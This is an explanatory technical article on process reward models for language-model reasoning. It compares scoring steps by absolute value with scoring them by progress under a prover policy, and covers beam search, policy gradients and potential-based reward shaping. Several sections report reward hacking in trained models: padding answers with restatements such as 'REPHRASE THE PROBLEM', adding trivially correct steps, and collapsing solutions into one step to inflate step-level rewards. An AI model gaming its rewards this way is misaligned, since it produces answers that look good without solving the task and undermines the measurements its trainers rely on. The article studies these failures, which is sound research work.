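# Rewarding reasoning steps by progress under a separate prover policy, or by their absolute value

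## Reasoning steps, success probabilities and the two ways to score a step

A process reward is a score for a single intermediate step in a language model's written reasoning, while an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Process rewards are used to guide a model's search for a solution and to train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

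The usual automatic way to score a step is to estimate how likely the model is to finish correctly after writing it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring the step by how much it changed that likelihood, which the paper calls progress, and measuring the change with a second model instead of the one being trained. Both scores use the same few definitions from reinforcement learning, which long predate language models and become unusually simple when the task is to solve a problem in writing.

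### A solution as a sequence of steps

A model receives a mathematics problem and writes its solution line by line. Each line is a step, and the problem together with all the steps so far is a prefix. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state, the next step is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used this setup in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The base policy, written π, is the model that search or training is meant to improve.

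Writing a step changes the state in an entirely predictable way. A robot that sends the same command to its motors twice may end up in two different positions, but a line of text appended to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, point out a further convenience: anyone can return to the middle of a solution by feeding the partial text back into the model. Typical reinforcement learning environments only allow a restart from the beginning. (Their formal account treats each token, a word or fragment of a word, as an action, but for efficiency they too group the tokens of a reasoning step and compute one number for the group.)

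The outcome reward is given only at the end of a solution, and is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Setlur and colleagues check the answer with a simple pattern match against the known solution, so the reward is easy to compute, but it does not depend on how the model reached the answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems using final-answer correctness alone, then asked human raters to read the solutions that had ended correctly. About 20 percent of those contained at least one wrong step, though the figure ranges from 8 to 32 percent depending on whether both raters had to agree on the error or one was enough.

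### V, Q and progress

The value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from s. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines value more generally as the expected sum of future rewards. Here the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected sum is the probability of success.

Q(s, a) is the success probability after the policy has written step a at prefix s. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over all the steps the policy might write there, weighted by how often it writes them. The difference between the two is the advantage of the step, or its progress:

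A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Because appending a step is deterministic and pays no reward of its own, V and Q at neighbouring points of a solution are the same number. Let sₕ be the prefix before step aₕ. That prefix is nothing more than the previous prefix sₕ₋₁ with the previous step aₕ₋₁ attached, so "the chance of success from sₕ" and "the chance of success after writing aₕ₋₁ at sₕ₋₁" describe the same text and the same policy. Hence V(sₕ) = Q(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁), and progress is the difference between two consecutive Q values:

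A(sₕ, aₕ) = Q(sₕ, aₕ) − Q(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)

For the first step there is no earlier Q, and V of the bare problem takes its place.

In an invented example, a problem asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, and a weak model solves it 20 percent of the time. On one attempt, the model writes three steps. It first observes that the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four: 2, 4, 3, 1. It then computes 7⁵ = 16,807, which is true but could lead the model to keep computing larger powers. Finally, it notes that 100 is a multiple of 4 and correctly concludes that the remainder is 1.

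| Step | V, before the step | Q, after the step | Progress A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remainders repeat in a cycle of four | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2. 7⁵ = 16,807 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3. 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

The absolute value scores of the three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. Their progress scores are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6, which add up to the total increase from 0.2 to 1.0. The second step has a fairly good value score because the model still has a 40 percent chance of success after it, twice what it had at the start. Its progress score is negative because it was the only step that lowered that chance.

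At any prefix, progress under the policy's own success rate averages to zero over the steps the policy might write, so it measures how good a step is relative to what the policy would otherwise have done. If the model opens with the cycle observation a quarter of the time, its other openings must lead to success only 10 percent of the time on average, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2.

These probabilities can't be read directly from the model, so researchers usually estimate them from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. If four of eight rollouts from a prefix end correctly, its estimated value is 0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that this average is unbiased, and that more rollouts make it steadier but require more sampling. In their measurements on MATH, a collection of competition problems, most steps had little or no advantage over the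 step before. In one solution they show, a single step accounted for all the progress, and the model always finished correctly after it.

### From human labels to rollout labels

Running rollouts at every step of every solution takes a lot of compute, and at deployment there is no known answer to check them against. Developers therefore train a separate model to predict the score. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, usually by predicting whether its answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step.

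A process reward model learns to predict the labels it is trained on, and the first labels came from people. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. They labelled the steps before that mistake as correct, and that mistake and all later steps as incorrect. This yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

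Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same thing on a far larger scale at OpenAI. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the best use of the labellers' time, the team showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, and it used labels only up to the first error. The trained model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When it picked the best of many sampled solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems, well ahead of an outcome reward model. The two reward models were trained on quite different data, so that gap alone is weak evidence for process labels, but process labels also did better in a smaller experiment where only the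 labels differed and the solutions were the same. Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

These labels measure correctness, not V, Q or A. The second step in the example above is arithmetically correct, but it lowered this model's chance of success. A labeller following the OpenAI scheme would probably have marked it neutral, a category that includes poor suggestions that are technically valid. A model can also write a false line and then correct it, in which case the wrong step barely lowers its chance of success.

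Researchers moved away from human labels because of their expense. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made labelling automatic by redefining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the "completer", writes eight continuations from each step. The label is either the fraction that reach the right answer or, in a cruder version, 1 if any of them does. They labelled roughly 440,000 solutions this way, about six times as many as PRM800K contains. The fraction is a rollout estimate of Q under the completer, so the new method also changed what the scores mean.

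Human labels also transferred poorly between models. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a process reward model for Google's PaLM 2 on PRM800K and found it easy to exploit. Even choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions turned up wrong ones with high scores. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset differed too much from PaLM 2's, and switched to labels from their own model's rollouts.

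Rollout labels remain disputed. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, report that automatic step labels can still lag behind human ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that rollout labels require a lot of computation and can diverge from whether the step itself is correct. The second objection matters if a process reward model is supposed to find errors. For raising the rate of correct final answers, success probability is arguably the more relevant measure. Setlur and colleagues openly take that view, on the grounds that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer.

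### Two uses of a step score

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the applications of these models into reinforcement learning and search at the time of answering.

The simplest search needs no step scores at all. The model writes N complete solutions and an outcome reward model picks one. Beam search intervenes earlier. It keeps a fixed number B of prefixes, the beam, and extends them together:

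1. From each prefix in the beam, sample C candidate next steps from the base policy.
2. Score all B × C resulting prefixes with the process reward model.
3. Keep the B with the highest scores, discard the rest, and repeat until the solutions are complete.

With B = 4 and C = 3, each round produces twelve candidates and discards eight. The search never returns to discarded prefixes, so the choice of score matters, especially in the early rounds. The method is still in use. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this kind of search roughly matches the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

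Search leaves the model as it was. Training changes it, and the common family of methods is the policy gradient. The model writes solutions, each step receives a number called its credit, and the update shifts the model's parameters so that steps with positive credit become more probable and steps with negative credit less so, in proportion to the credit. Writing cₕ for the credit of step h, the direction of the update is

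E[ Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ) · cₕ ]

where ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ) is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of the step, and E denotes the average over sampled solutions.

If the outcome reward is the only reward, every step of a correct solution gets credit 1 and every step of a wrong one gets 0. A step's average credit over the ways the solution might continue is therefore Q. This signal is valid but noisy. In the example, the unhelpful second step has an average credit of 0.4, so training reinforces it, though less strongly than it reinforces better alternatives.

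Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise. A baseline is any number that depends on the prefix but not on the step chosen there. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard result that subtracting one leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its variance. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1, so a uniform push on all of them cancels out:

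Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The natural baseline is V(s), and subtracting it from Q gives the advantage. The second step then gets −0.1, so training directly lowers its probability. An ordinary policy gradient with this baseline therefore already uses progress under the base policy, even when only an outcome reward is specified.

Practical algorithms differ in how they obtain the baseline. Yang and colleagues describe the two most familiar ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict V at every token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no second network. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of five attempts at the remainder problem succeeds. The average is 0.2 and the standard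 deviation is 0.4, so the correct solution gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Every step in the correct solution gets the same 2, including the detour through 16,807. Deciding which steps deserve credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem, and scoring individual steps is one way to address it.

### What remains to choose

Scoring by value (Q) or by progress (A) ranks candidate steps at a single prefix in the same order, because Q and A differ by V, which is constant for that prefix. Beam search also compares steps from different prefixes, where the two rankings can differ. The second step of the example, which lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, ranks above a step that raises another prefix's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 when scored by value, but below it when scored by progress.

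All of these quantities depend on which model finishes the solution. A model that can solve the problem from any starting point would give the three example steps nearly identical values. Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a prover policy, written μ, by subtracting its success rate before a step from its success rate after it. The prover may be a different model from the base policy, either stronger or weaker, but the base policy still writes the steps.

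In training, a progress score can replace the outcome reward or supplement it. Setlur and colleagues supplement it by adding a weighted progress term to the base policy's own Q. The score's effect also depends on whether a step gets credit for the progress of later steps. If each step in the example receives only its own progress, the second step, a detour, gets −0.1 and becomes less likely. If it also receives the next step's progress, it gets −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5 and is reinforced.

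## Absolute value scores: the case for them and where they go wrong

Suppose a search has produced two unfinished solutions and has enough compute left to finish one. Q, the base policy's chance of reaching a correct answer from a given prefix, is 0.55 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so the search should finish the first. This holds even if Q was 0.60 for the first and 0.30 for the second a step ago, because those earlier values don't change the chance of success from here.

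A value score also means the same thing wherever it occurs, so a search can compare different prefixes directly. A progress score of +0.20 could describe a rise from 0.05 to 0.25 or from 0.75 to 0.95, but a prefix at 0.95 is a much better one to finish than a prefix at 0.25. Q and A rank steps from a single prefix in the same order, so progress has no advantage there either. Setlur and colleagues use a combination of value and progress to decide which prefixes stay in the beam, but they pick the final answer from the completed solutions by predicted Q alone.

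### Models that predict value

Math-Shepherd was an early and influential process reward model trained on rollouts. Wang and colleagues trained it on the cruder of its two kinds of label, which is 1 if any of the eight completions succeeds. They chose this label because it let them use an ordinary language-modelling setup, in which the model predicts one of two special words.

A model trained on the 1-or-0 labels learns to predict the probability that at least one of eight independent completions succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − Q)⁸ for a prefix with value Q. This is the prefix's value under a best-of-8 policy, which samples eight solutions and succeeds if any is correct. The order of prefixes stays the same, but the scores at the upper end are much closer together. A prefix with Q = 0.2 scores 0.83, while prefixes with Q = 0.55 and Q = 0.62 score 0.998 and 0.9996, a difference that a trained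 model is unlikely to reproduce.

Wang and colleagues tested the model mainly by reranking. They sampled 256 solutions per problem, gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and kept the highest-scoring one. Using solutions from three different models, this beat an outcome reward model by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points on 500 MATH problems. The margin was 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems that take fewer steps. Taking the minimum makes sense for correctness labels, since one false step can make a solution wrong. With exact value scores, the minimum would be unnecessary because the score after the last step would already be the probability that the answer is right.

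In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced OmegaPRM, which also scores a prefix by the average accuracy of completions sampled from it. Snell and colleagues guided beam search with a model of the base policy's own Q-values. This is the standard design that progress-based scores have to improve on.

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) gives the most developed theoretical defence of ranking steps by Q. Li and Li object that the usual training method classifies each step separately as correct or incorrect, ignoring how the steps of a solution relate to each other. They put Q on a log-odds scale, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and ask how the steps of a solution should rank under an ideal policy. They assume that such a policy, given a correct prefix, is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one, and that it succeeds more often from correct prefixes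 than from wrong ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument runs. Say the ideal policy writes a correct next step 90 percent of the time, then succeeds with probability 0.9 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Its value before the step is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A correct step raises the value slightly, from 0.82 to 0.90, because it removes the small risk of a mistake, while a wrong step lowers it sharply, to 0.10. Across a whole solution, later correct steps therefore score above earlier ones, and all correct steps score above the problem alone. Wrong steps score far below the problem alone, and later wrong steps score lower still. Li and Li train a model to reproduce this order by comparing the steps within a solution. Their model reached 51.4 percent accuracy when choosing among solutions sampled from Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the 500 MATH problems,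 compared with 39.8 percent for a classification-based model.

This is good evidence that relations between steps are useful in training a verifier, but weaker evidence about the Q of a real base policy. A weak model can write a true line that makes success less likely, as the computation of 7⁵ did in the remainder problem, and the theorem rules that out only by assuming an ideal policy. The derivation also treats all correct continuations as equally promising. Li and Li themselves conclude that the reward their Q implies for an individual step is the advantage. So even this defence of Q supports ranking by value, but not rewarding a model with the value of every step.

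### When the beam compares steps from different prefixes

Setlur and colleagues criticise value-guided beam search because Q combines how good a step is with how good the prefix before it was. A mediocre step on a promising prefix can therefore outscore an excellent step on a poor one. Their example has two prefixes and three candidate steps, of which the search keeps two. The following numbers have the same structure, with progress measured under the base policy and weighted by 0.5.

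| Candidate | V, before the step | Q, after the step | Progress A | Q + 0.5A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1, first step | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Prefix 1, second step | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| Prefix 2, only step | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.60 |

Ranking by Q keeps both continuations of prefix 1, including the one that made matters worse, and drops prefix 2. Ranking by Q + 0.5A keeps the continuations scoring 0.62 and 0.50, one from each prefix. Any weight α on A above 0.2 produces the same beam.

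So far, the table supports choosing the beam by Q. The discarded prefix in the second case has the better chance of success, 0.55 against 0.50. Suppose the search stops here, the base policy writes one independent completion from each surviving prefix, and a perfect checker accepts a correct answer from either. The beam chosen by Q then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.38 × 0.45 = 0.829, and the beam chosen by the combined score succeeds with probability 1 − 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.81. Preferring the second beam requires a further premise, and at least two are reasonable.

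One is that the scores are uncertain in a way that siblings share. For a fixed piece of text the true success probability is a fixed number, but a trained verifier only estimates it. If the verifier has overlooked a false line in prefix 1, it has overlooked it for both continuations. Let p be the probability that prefix 1 is sound, and suppose that both continuations fail if it isn't. To keep their average success rates at 0.62 and 0.55, they must succeed at rates of 0.62/p and 0.55/p when the prefix is sound. The chance that at least one succeeds then works out as

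1.17 − 0.341/p

which equals 0.829 when p = 1 and falls to about 0.68 when p = 0.7. The mixed beam stays at 0.81, provided prefix 2 does not share the flaw. The two beams break even at p ≈ 0.947, so a little over 5 percent doubt about prefix 1 is enough to make the mixed beam the better choice. Verifiers are often wrong by more than that, which makes this a serious argument. However, it is an argument for diversity. A rule that keeps at most one continuation of each prefix would have picked the same beam without calculating progress at all.

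The other premise is that more search will follow. Q measures how likely the base policy is to succeed if it writes the rest of the solution without search. A beam search instead samples several next steps and keeps the best, so it benefits from prefixes whose next steps vary widely in value. For example, every next step from the 0.55 prefix might leave it at 0.55, while next steps from the 0.50 prefix lead to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the search samples three steps from each prefix and scores them accurately, it has a seven in eight chance of finding a 0.9 step from the second, so its best candidate there has an expected value of 0.80, compared with 0.55 from the first.

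This argument also has a gap, because it treats past progress as evidence of future progress. A rise from 0.30 to 0.50 on the last step does not imply that the next step has more room to improve than it would from another prefix. A prefix that fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and then recovered to 0.50 would receive the same bonus. Prefixes that have recently improved may tend to improve further, but only experiments can support that claim about how models solve problems.

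Setlur and colleagues write that mixing step and prefix will not matter for every problem, and in particular will not matter when the beam has unlimited room. They claim that under a limited budget it can cause the search to keep bad steps, and they measure gains from the combined score, though with progress taken under a different prover policy. The example in the table shows that value and progress can lead to different beams, but the case for preferring one depends on the measured gains.

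### When training adds the scores up

Value scores can cause a different problem in reinforcement learning when each step receives its Q as a reward and the training algorithm credits the step with all the rewards from that point to the end. A solution's total is then the sum of its value scores. Because these scores are never negative, longer solutions tend to collect more reward.

The three steps of the remainder problem have value scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, for a total of 1.9. If the model first restates the question, leaving its chance of success at 0.2, the total rises to 2.1. With five restatements, it rises to 2.9. None of the restatements makes a correct answer more likely, and their progress scores would all be zero.

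The effect is larger when the value comes from a strong prover. Such a prover might solve the problem 95 percent of the time, both from the bare question and after a restatement. If its value score has a weight of 0.5, ten restatements followed by a wrong answer earn at least 4.75, while a correct three-step solution earns at most 2.5 (1 for the outcome and up to 1.5 from the prover). A long run of restatements followed by a correct solution would earn the most, but a model that cannot yet solve the problem can learn the restatements first.

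Setlur and colleagues saw something that looks very much like this when they trained a base policy on Q(π) + αQ(μ), the value under the base policy plus a weighted value under the prover, instead of their recommended Q(π) + αA(μ). Across several runs, training settled on degenerate solutions. In the examples they print, the model begins every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and the rest is short and mostly poor. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the model writes the right formula but gives 104,005 instead of 12,650. It does add five consecutive integers correctly. The paper's main text describes the failure more strongly, saying that the trained policies only rephrase the question and do not solve it.

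They attribute this to variance, meaning noise in the training updates. The rephrasing step earns a positive reward under Q(μ), so the model gets stuck in a local optimum and never finds solutions that would earn more. They point out that Q(μ) and A(μ) would give identical updates if training used the scores of all possible steps at a prefix. In practice, training uses only a few samples, and subtracting the prover's success rate from before the step makes the updates steadier.

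The baseline result from the previous section shows why this could be right. If a step's process credit is only its own score, V(μ) acts as a baseline, and subtracting it from Q(μ) changes only the noise. Without the subtraction, when the prover succeeds 95 percent of the time, every opening the model samples receives a large positive credit, so training pushes up the probability of each one. These effects cancel only on average, so with few samples, an opening that appears a little too often gains probability, appears more often still, and may dominate before the model has tried many others.

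The explanation that the model is rewarded for each extra step assumes instead that a step is also credited with the scores of the steps after it. An early restatement then increases the total reward, because it adds its own score and the model can still earn every score it would have earned without it. Better baselines would not fix this, since the long solutions do have higher totals.

If the padding came from collecting reward at every step, the model should produce many filler steps, but the printed examples contain one rephrasing line followed by a very brief attempt. The paper's training objective also credits each step with only its own process score, since it holds fixed the distribution of prefixes on which steps are evaluated. However, the paper describes the rewards in its experiments as dense, per-step rewards, which many reinforcement learning implementations would add up along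 the solution. On balance, the variance explanation fits these runs somewhat better. A direct test would keep Q(μ), add up the rewards, subtract an accurate baseline for the total and count the steps. If the padding remained, variance could not be the main cause.

Per-step value rewards sometimes work in training. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using the Math-Shepherd model to reward it at the end of each step. Its accuracy rose from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH and from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K. With an outcome reward model instead, it reached 31.3 and 81.8 percent. The researchers also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, used very small learning rates and limited sequences to 512 tokens, all of which would have left little room for padding. The accuracy figures do not show whether the solutions grew longer.

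### A failure with no extra steps

Rewarding steps by their value can fail even when the number of steps is fixed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves this by constructing a task that always takes two steps and a policy whose Q values, used as rewards, lead training to the wrong solution.

The first step is a choice between routes B and C, and it earns no reward by itself. The second step earns either 1 or 0 on route B, and either 2/3 or 1/2 on route C. The best plan is to take route B and then the step that earns 1.

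The values come from a poor policy μ. It always chooses the step that earns 0 after route B and the step that earns 1/2 after route C, so its Q values for entering B and C are 0 and 1/2. The second step is the last, so its Q is its reward. A learner that picks the best second step on each route and adds up the Q values gets the following totals.

| Route | Q of the first step | Q of the best second step | Sum of Q | True reward |
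|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

The learner takes route C, because 7/6 is greater than 1, and ends up with 2/3 where it could have had 1. The loss of 1/3 is the bound in the theorem. Jia and colleagues conclude that using an approximate Q function as the reward, a widespread practice in language model training, is theoretically incorrect. (Advantages under the same bad policy, added up over both steps, would favour route B.)

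This failure does not involve padding. The sum counts future success twice, once as a forecast when the learner enters the route and again when the reward arrives. The forecast also describes what μ would do next, which may be quite different from what the learner would do. Route B resembles a powerful method that μ always misapplies, and route C resembles a mediocre method that μ applies tolerably well, so a learner that could have mastered the powerful method gets a bonus for avoiding it.

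Whether this example applies to mathematics problems depends on how capable the model is. The example needs a route on which even the best finish earns only 2/3. No such route exists if the checker is exact, rewards are 1 and 0, and the model can write any solution. Wherever μ has some chance of success, a correct finish exists, and writing it would raise the total by ending on a score of 1. Summed Q could still encourage padding and roundabout methods, but a perfect optimiser would end with the right answer. Real models have limited skill, so the example applies to them again: 2/3 can represent the highest success rate the model can reach by method C, while method B would let it succeed every time. The theorem shows that some task and some scoring policy produce this loss, but it doesn't establish how common such cases are.

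### Would an average do better?

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that a model can also exploit the average of its step scores, which is an obvious alternative if sums encourage extra steps. Their scores measure whether another language model judges a step correct, rather than the chance of eventual success. The result therefore applies to value scores only by analogy, but the mechanism is general enough to make the analogy useful.

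In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics with GRPO, comparing 16 solutions to each problem. In one version of the reward, 60 percent came from a judge's verdict on the final answer and 40 percent from the fraction of steps that the judge marked correct. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. One problem that the model solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several intermediate calculations. This version had the lowest test accuracy of the four ways of using the judge's output that were compared.

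The extra steps raise the reward by diluting the incorrect ones. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, the step component contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Ten more trivially correct steps bring the fraction to 18 out of 20 and the contribution to 0.36. This small increase matters when all 16 solutions receive the same verdict, because only the fraction of correct steps then distinguishes them, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences into full-sized training signals.

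An average of value scores would have the same weakness. Suppose a strong prover gives the two steps of a failed solution scores of 0.3 and 0, for an average of 0.15. Adding ten restatements at the start, each scoring 0.95, would raise the average to about 0.82.

Rahman and colleagues also saw the opposite behaviour. Another of their reward schemes gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. Without an additional penalty on the step count, the model learned to put its entire solution in a single step. The judge usually marked the opening part of that step as correct, so the solution received the full reward of 1.

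## When a progress reward changes what the model learns

When training adds up the rewards along a solution, progress scores don't encourage padding the way value scores do. In the remainder problem, the progress scores add up to 0.8 no matter how many restatements the model writes, because their sum is the final outcome (1) minus the starting success rate (0.2).

The total progress score depends only on where the solution started and how it ended. Whether a prover policy influences what the model learns therefore depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into credit. Summed credit gives each step its own progress score plus the scores of all later steps, while one-step credit gives it only its own score.

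### Why summed credit cancels the prover

Let Vμ(s) be the prover's success rate from prefix s, and let Qμ and Aμ be its value and progress scores. A step only appends text, so the prover's success rate after one step is also its success rate before the next. Once the solution is complete, the prover has nothing left to write, and its success rate equals the outcome reward R. For a three-step solution, the progress scores add up to

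[Vμ(s₂) − Vμ(s₁)] + [Vμ(s₃) − Vμ(s₂)] + [R − Vμ(s₃)] = R − Vμ(s₁)

Every intermediate success rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). This cancellation happens with any number of steps, and also when the sum starts partway through a solution. The summed credit of step h is therefore R − Vμ(sₕ).

The subtracted Vμ(sₕ) acts as a baseline, so training on summed progress gives the same average update as training on the outcome alone, whatever the prover. If progress supplements the outcome reward with weight α, the credit becomes

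R + α(R − Vμ(sₕ)) = (1 + α)R − αVμ(sₕ)

and the average update is 1 + α times the outcome-only update, in the same direction. The best policy is also the same, because the total reward for a solution is (1 + α)R minus a constant for each problem.

The prover still affects the noise. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 20 percent of the time. At the start of the problem, the average squared credit is 0.2 with no baseline, 0.16 with a prover that also succeeds 20 percent of the time, and 0.8 with a prover that always succeeds. A very strong prover can therefore make training on a hard problem noisier under summed credit than using no prover.

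### The connection with reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this cancellation long before they trained language models to reason. They often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. The danger is that the learner pursues the extra rewards at the expense of the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Their method gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each move from s to s′ by

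F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces rewards for each step of delay. (Here γ = 1, meaning no reduction.) Whatever the potential function, the best policy stays the same. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change to the rewards may produce a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

The prover's success rate is a natural choice of potential, but progress scores differ from pure shaping at the end of a solution. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length, the guarantee requires every final state to have a potential of zero. Shaping then changes the total reward by −Φ(s₁), a constant that *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, also derives. Progress scores instead give a finished correct solution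 a success rate of 1, and change the total by R − Vμ(s₁). The extra R is a second copy of the outcome reward, which explains the factor of 1 + α, and it does no harm because training is meant to increase that reward.

The final score matters more when a trained model estimates the scores. If the model gives a finished wrong solution 0.4 instead of 0, the step rewards add up to 0.4 minus the starting score, and training begins to reward wrong solutions that the model scores too high. Developers can prevent this by using the checked outcome as the final score. Errors in the intermediate scores then cancel, however large they are, because the sum adds and subtracts each score once.

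A potential can still greatly affect the speed of learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q values and corrects it after each move. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping has the same effect in Q-learning as adding the potential to the table's initial values. When the goal is distant and these values are too low, the learner may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once. In deterministic tasks, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time. A policy gradient method has no such table, so the potential acts only as a baseline.

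### Any policy's progress is a valid reward

Jia and colleagues, who showed that summed Q values can mislead training, also proved that the advantage function of any policy, which measures progress, is a valid process reward. Their proof uses the performance difference lemma. By this lemma, if J is a policy's success rate, J(π) − J(μ) equals the total of Aμ over a solution, averaged over solutions written by π. This follows from the same telescoping sum as before. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, a policy that maximises average total progress also maximises its success rate.

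Their theorem also covers a trained model that only approximates progress. A policy that maximises total predicted progress has a success rate within 2H√C · ε of the best possible. Here H is the number of steps, ε is the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and C is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a particular step more often than that distribution does.

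For language models, C can be enormous because two solutions with different first lines never share a later prefix. With ten steps and ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰ complete solutions, so C is at least 10¹⁰, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the error ε is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem therefore shows that exact progress is safe to maximise, but gives little assurance about a trained verifier. The bound is also too loose for verifiers that compute progress by subtracting successive value predictions, because it adds up errors at different steps when most of them would cancel.

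In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models to write formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that can check each command, or tactic, in a proof. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. Kim and Yun interpret these scores as a coarse form of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the chance of completing a valid proof from the current point in the proof, but they claim no formal guarantee of optimality.

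They are right not to, because the shaping theorem requires a single potential for each state. As they point out, the scores of any one proof can be written as differences in potential by working backwards from zero at the end, but different proofs of the same theorem then need different potentials. A valid three-tactic proof gives the theorem statement a potential of −3, while a three-tactic proof that fails at the last tactic gives it 0.2. *TACO* contains a similar disclaimer, because its estimate of success is only approximate and it applies the signal through GRPO's group normalisation instead of exactly at each step.

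### How one-step credit keeps the prover in the update

Setlur and colleagues also introduce progress as a kind of reward shaping, but their training objective differs from it in an important respect. The objective is

E[R] + α Σₕ E[Aμ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where E[R] is the base policy's success rate. In the progress term, the base policy π writes the steps aₕ, but the prefixes sₕ come from π′, the same policy before the current update. The distribution of prefixes therefore stays fixed while π changes.

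The update follows from differentiating both parts with respect to π. The success rate contributes the usual policy gradient, which weights each step by Qπ, the base policy's own value score. In the progress term, only the probability of each step at a given prefix can change:

∇ Σₐ π(a | s) Aμ(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) Aμ(s, a)

At the start of an update π′ and π are the same, so the two contributions combine into

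E[ Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ) · (Qπ(sₕ, aₕ) + αAμ(sₕ, aₕ)) ]

Setlur and colleagues call the quantity in the inner brackets the effective reward. The prover influences the derivative because the objective holds the distribution of prefixes fixed. If that distribution changed with π, the derivative would include an extra term, because an early step changes which prefixes come later. Each step would then also get credit for the progress after it, and the prover's contribution would cancel.

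One-step credit is Qμ(s, a) − Vμ(s), while summed credit, averaged over the ways a solution might continue, is Qπ(s, a) − Vμ(s). Both subtract the same baseline from a success rate after the step, but one-step credit uses the prover's success rate and summed credit uses the base policy's.

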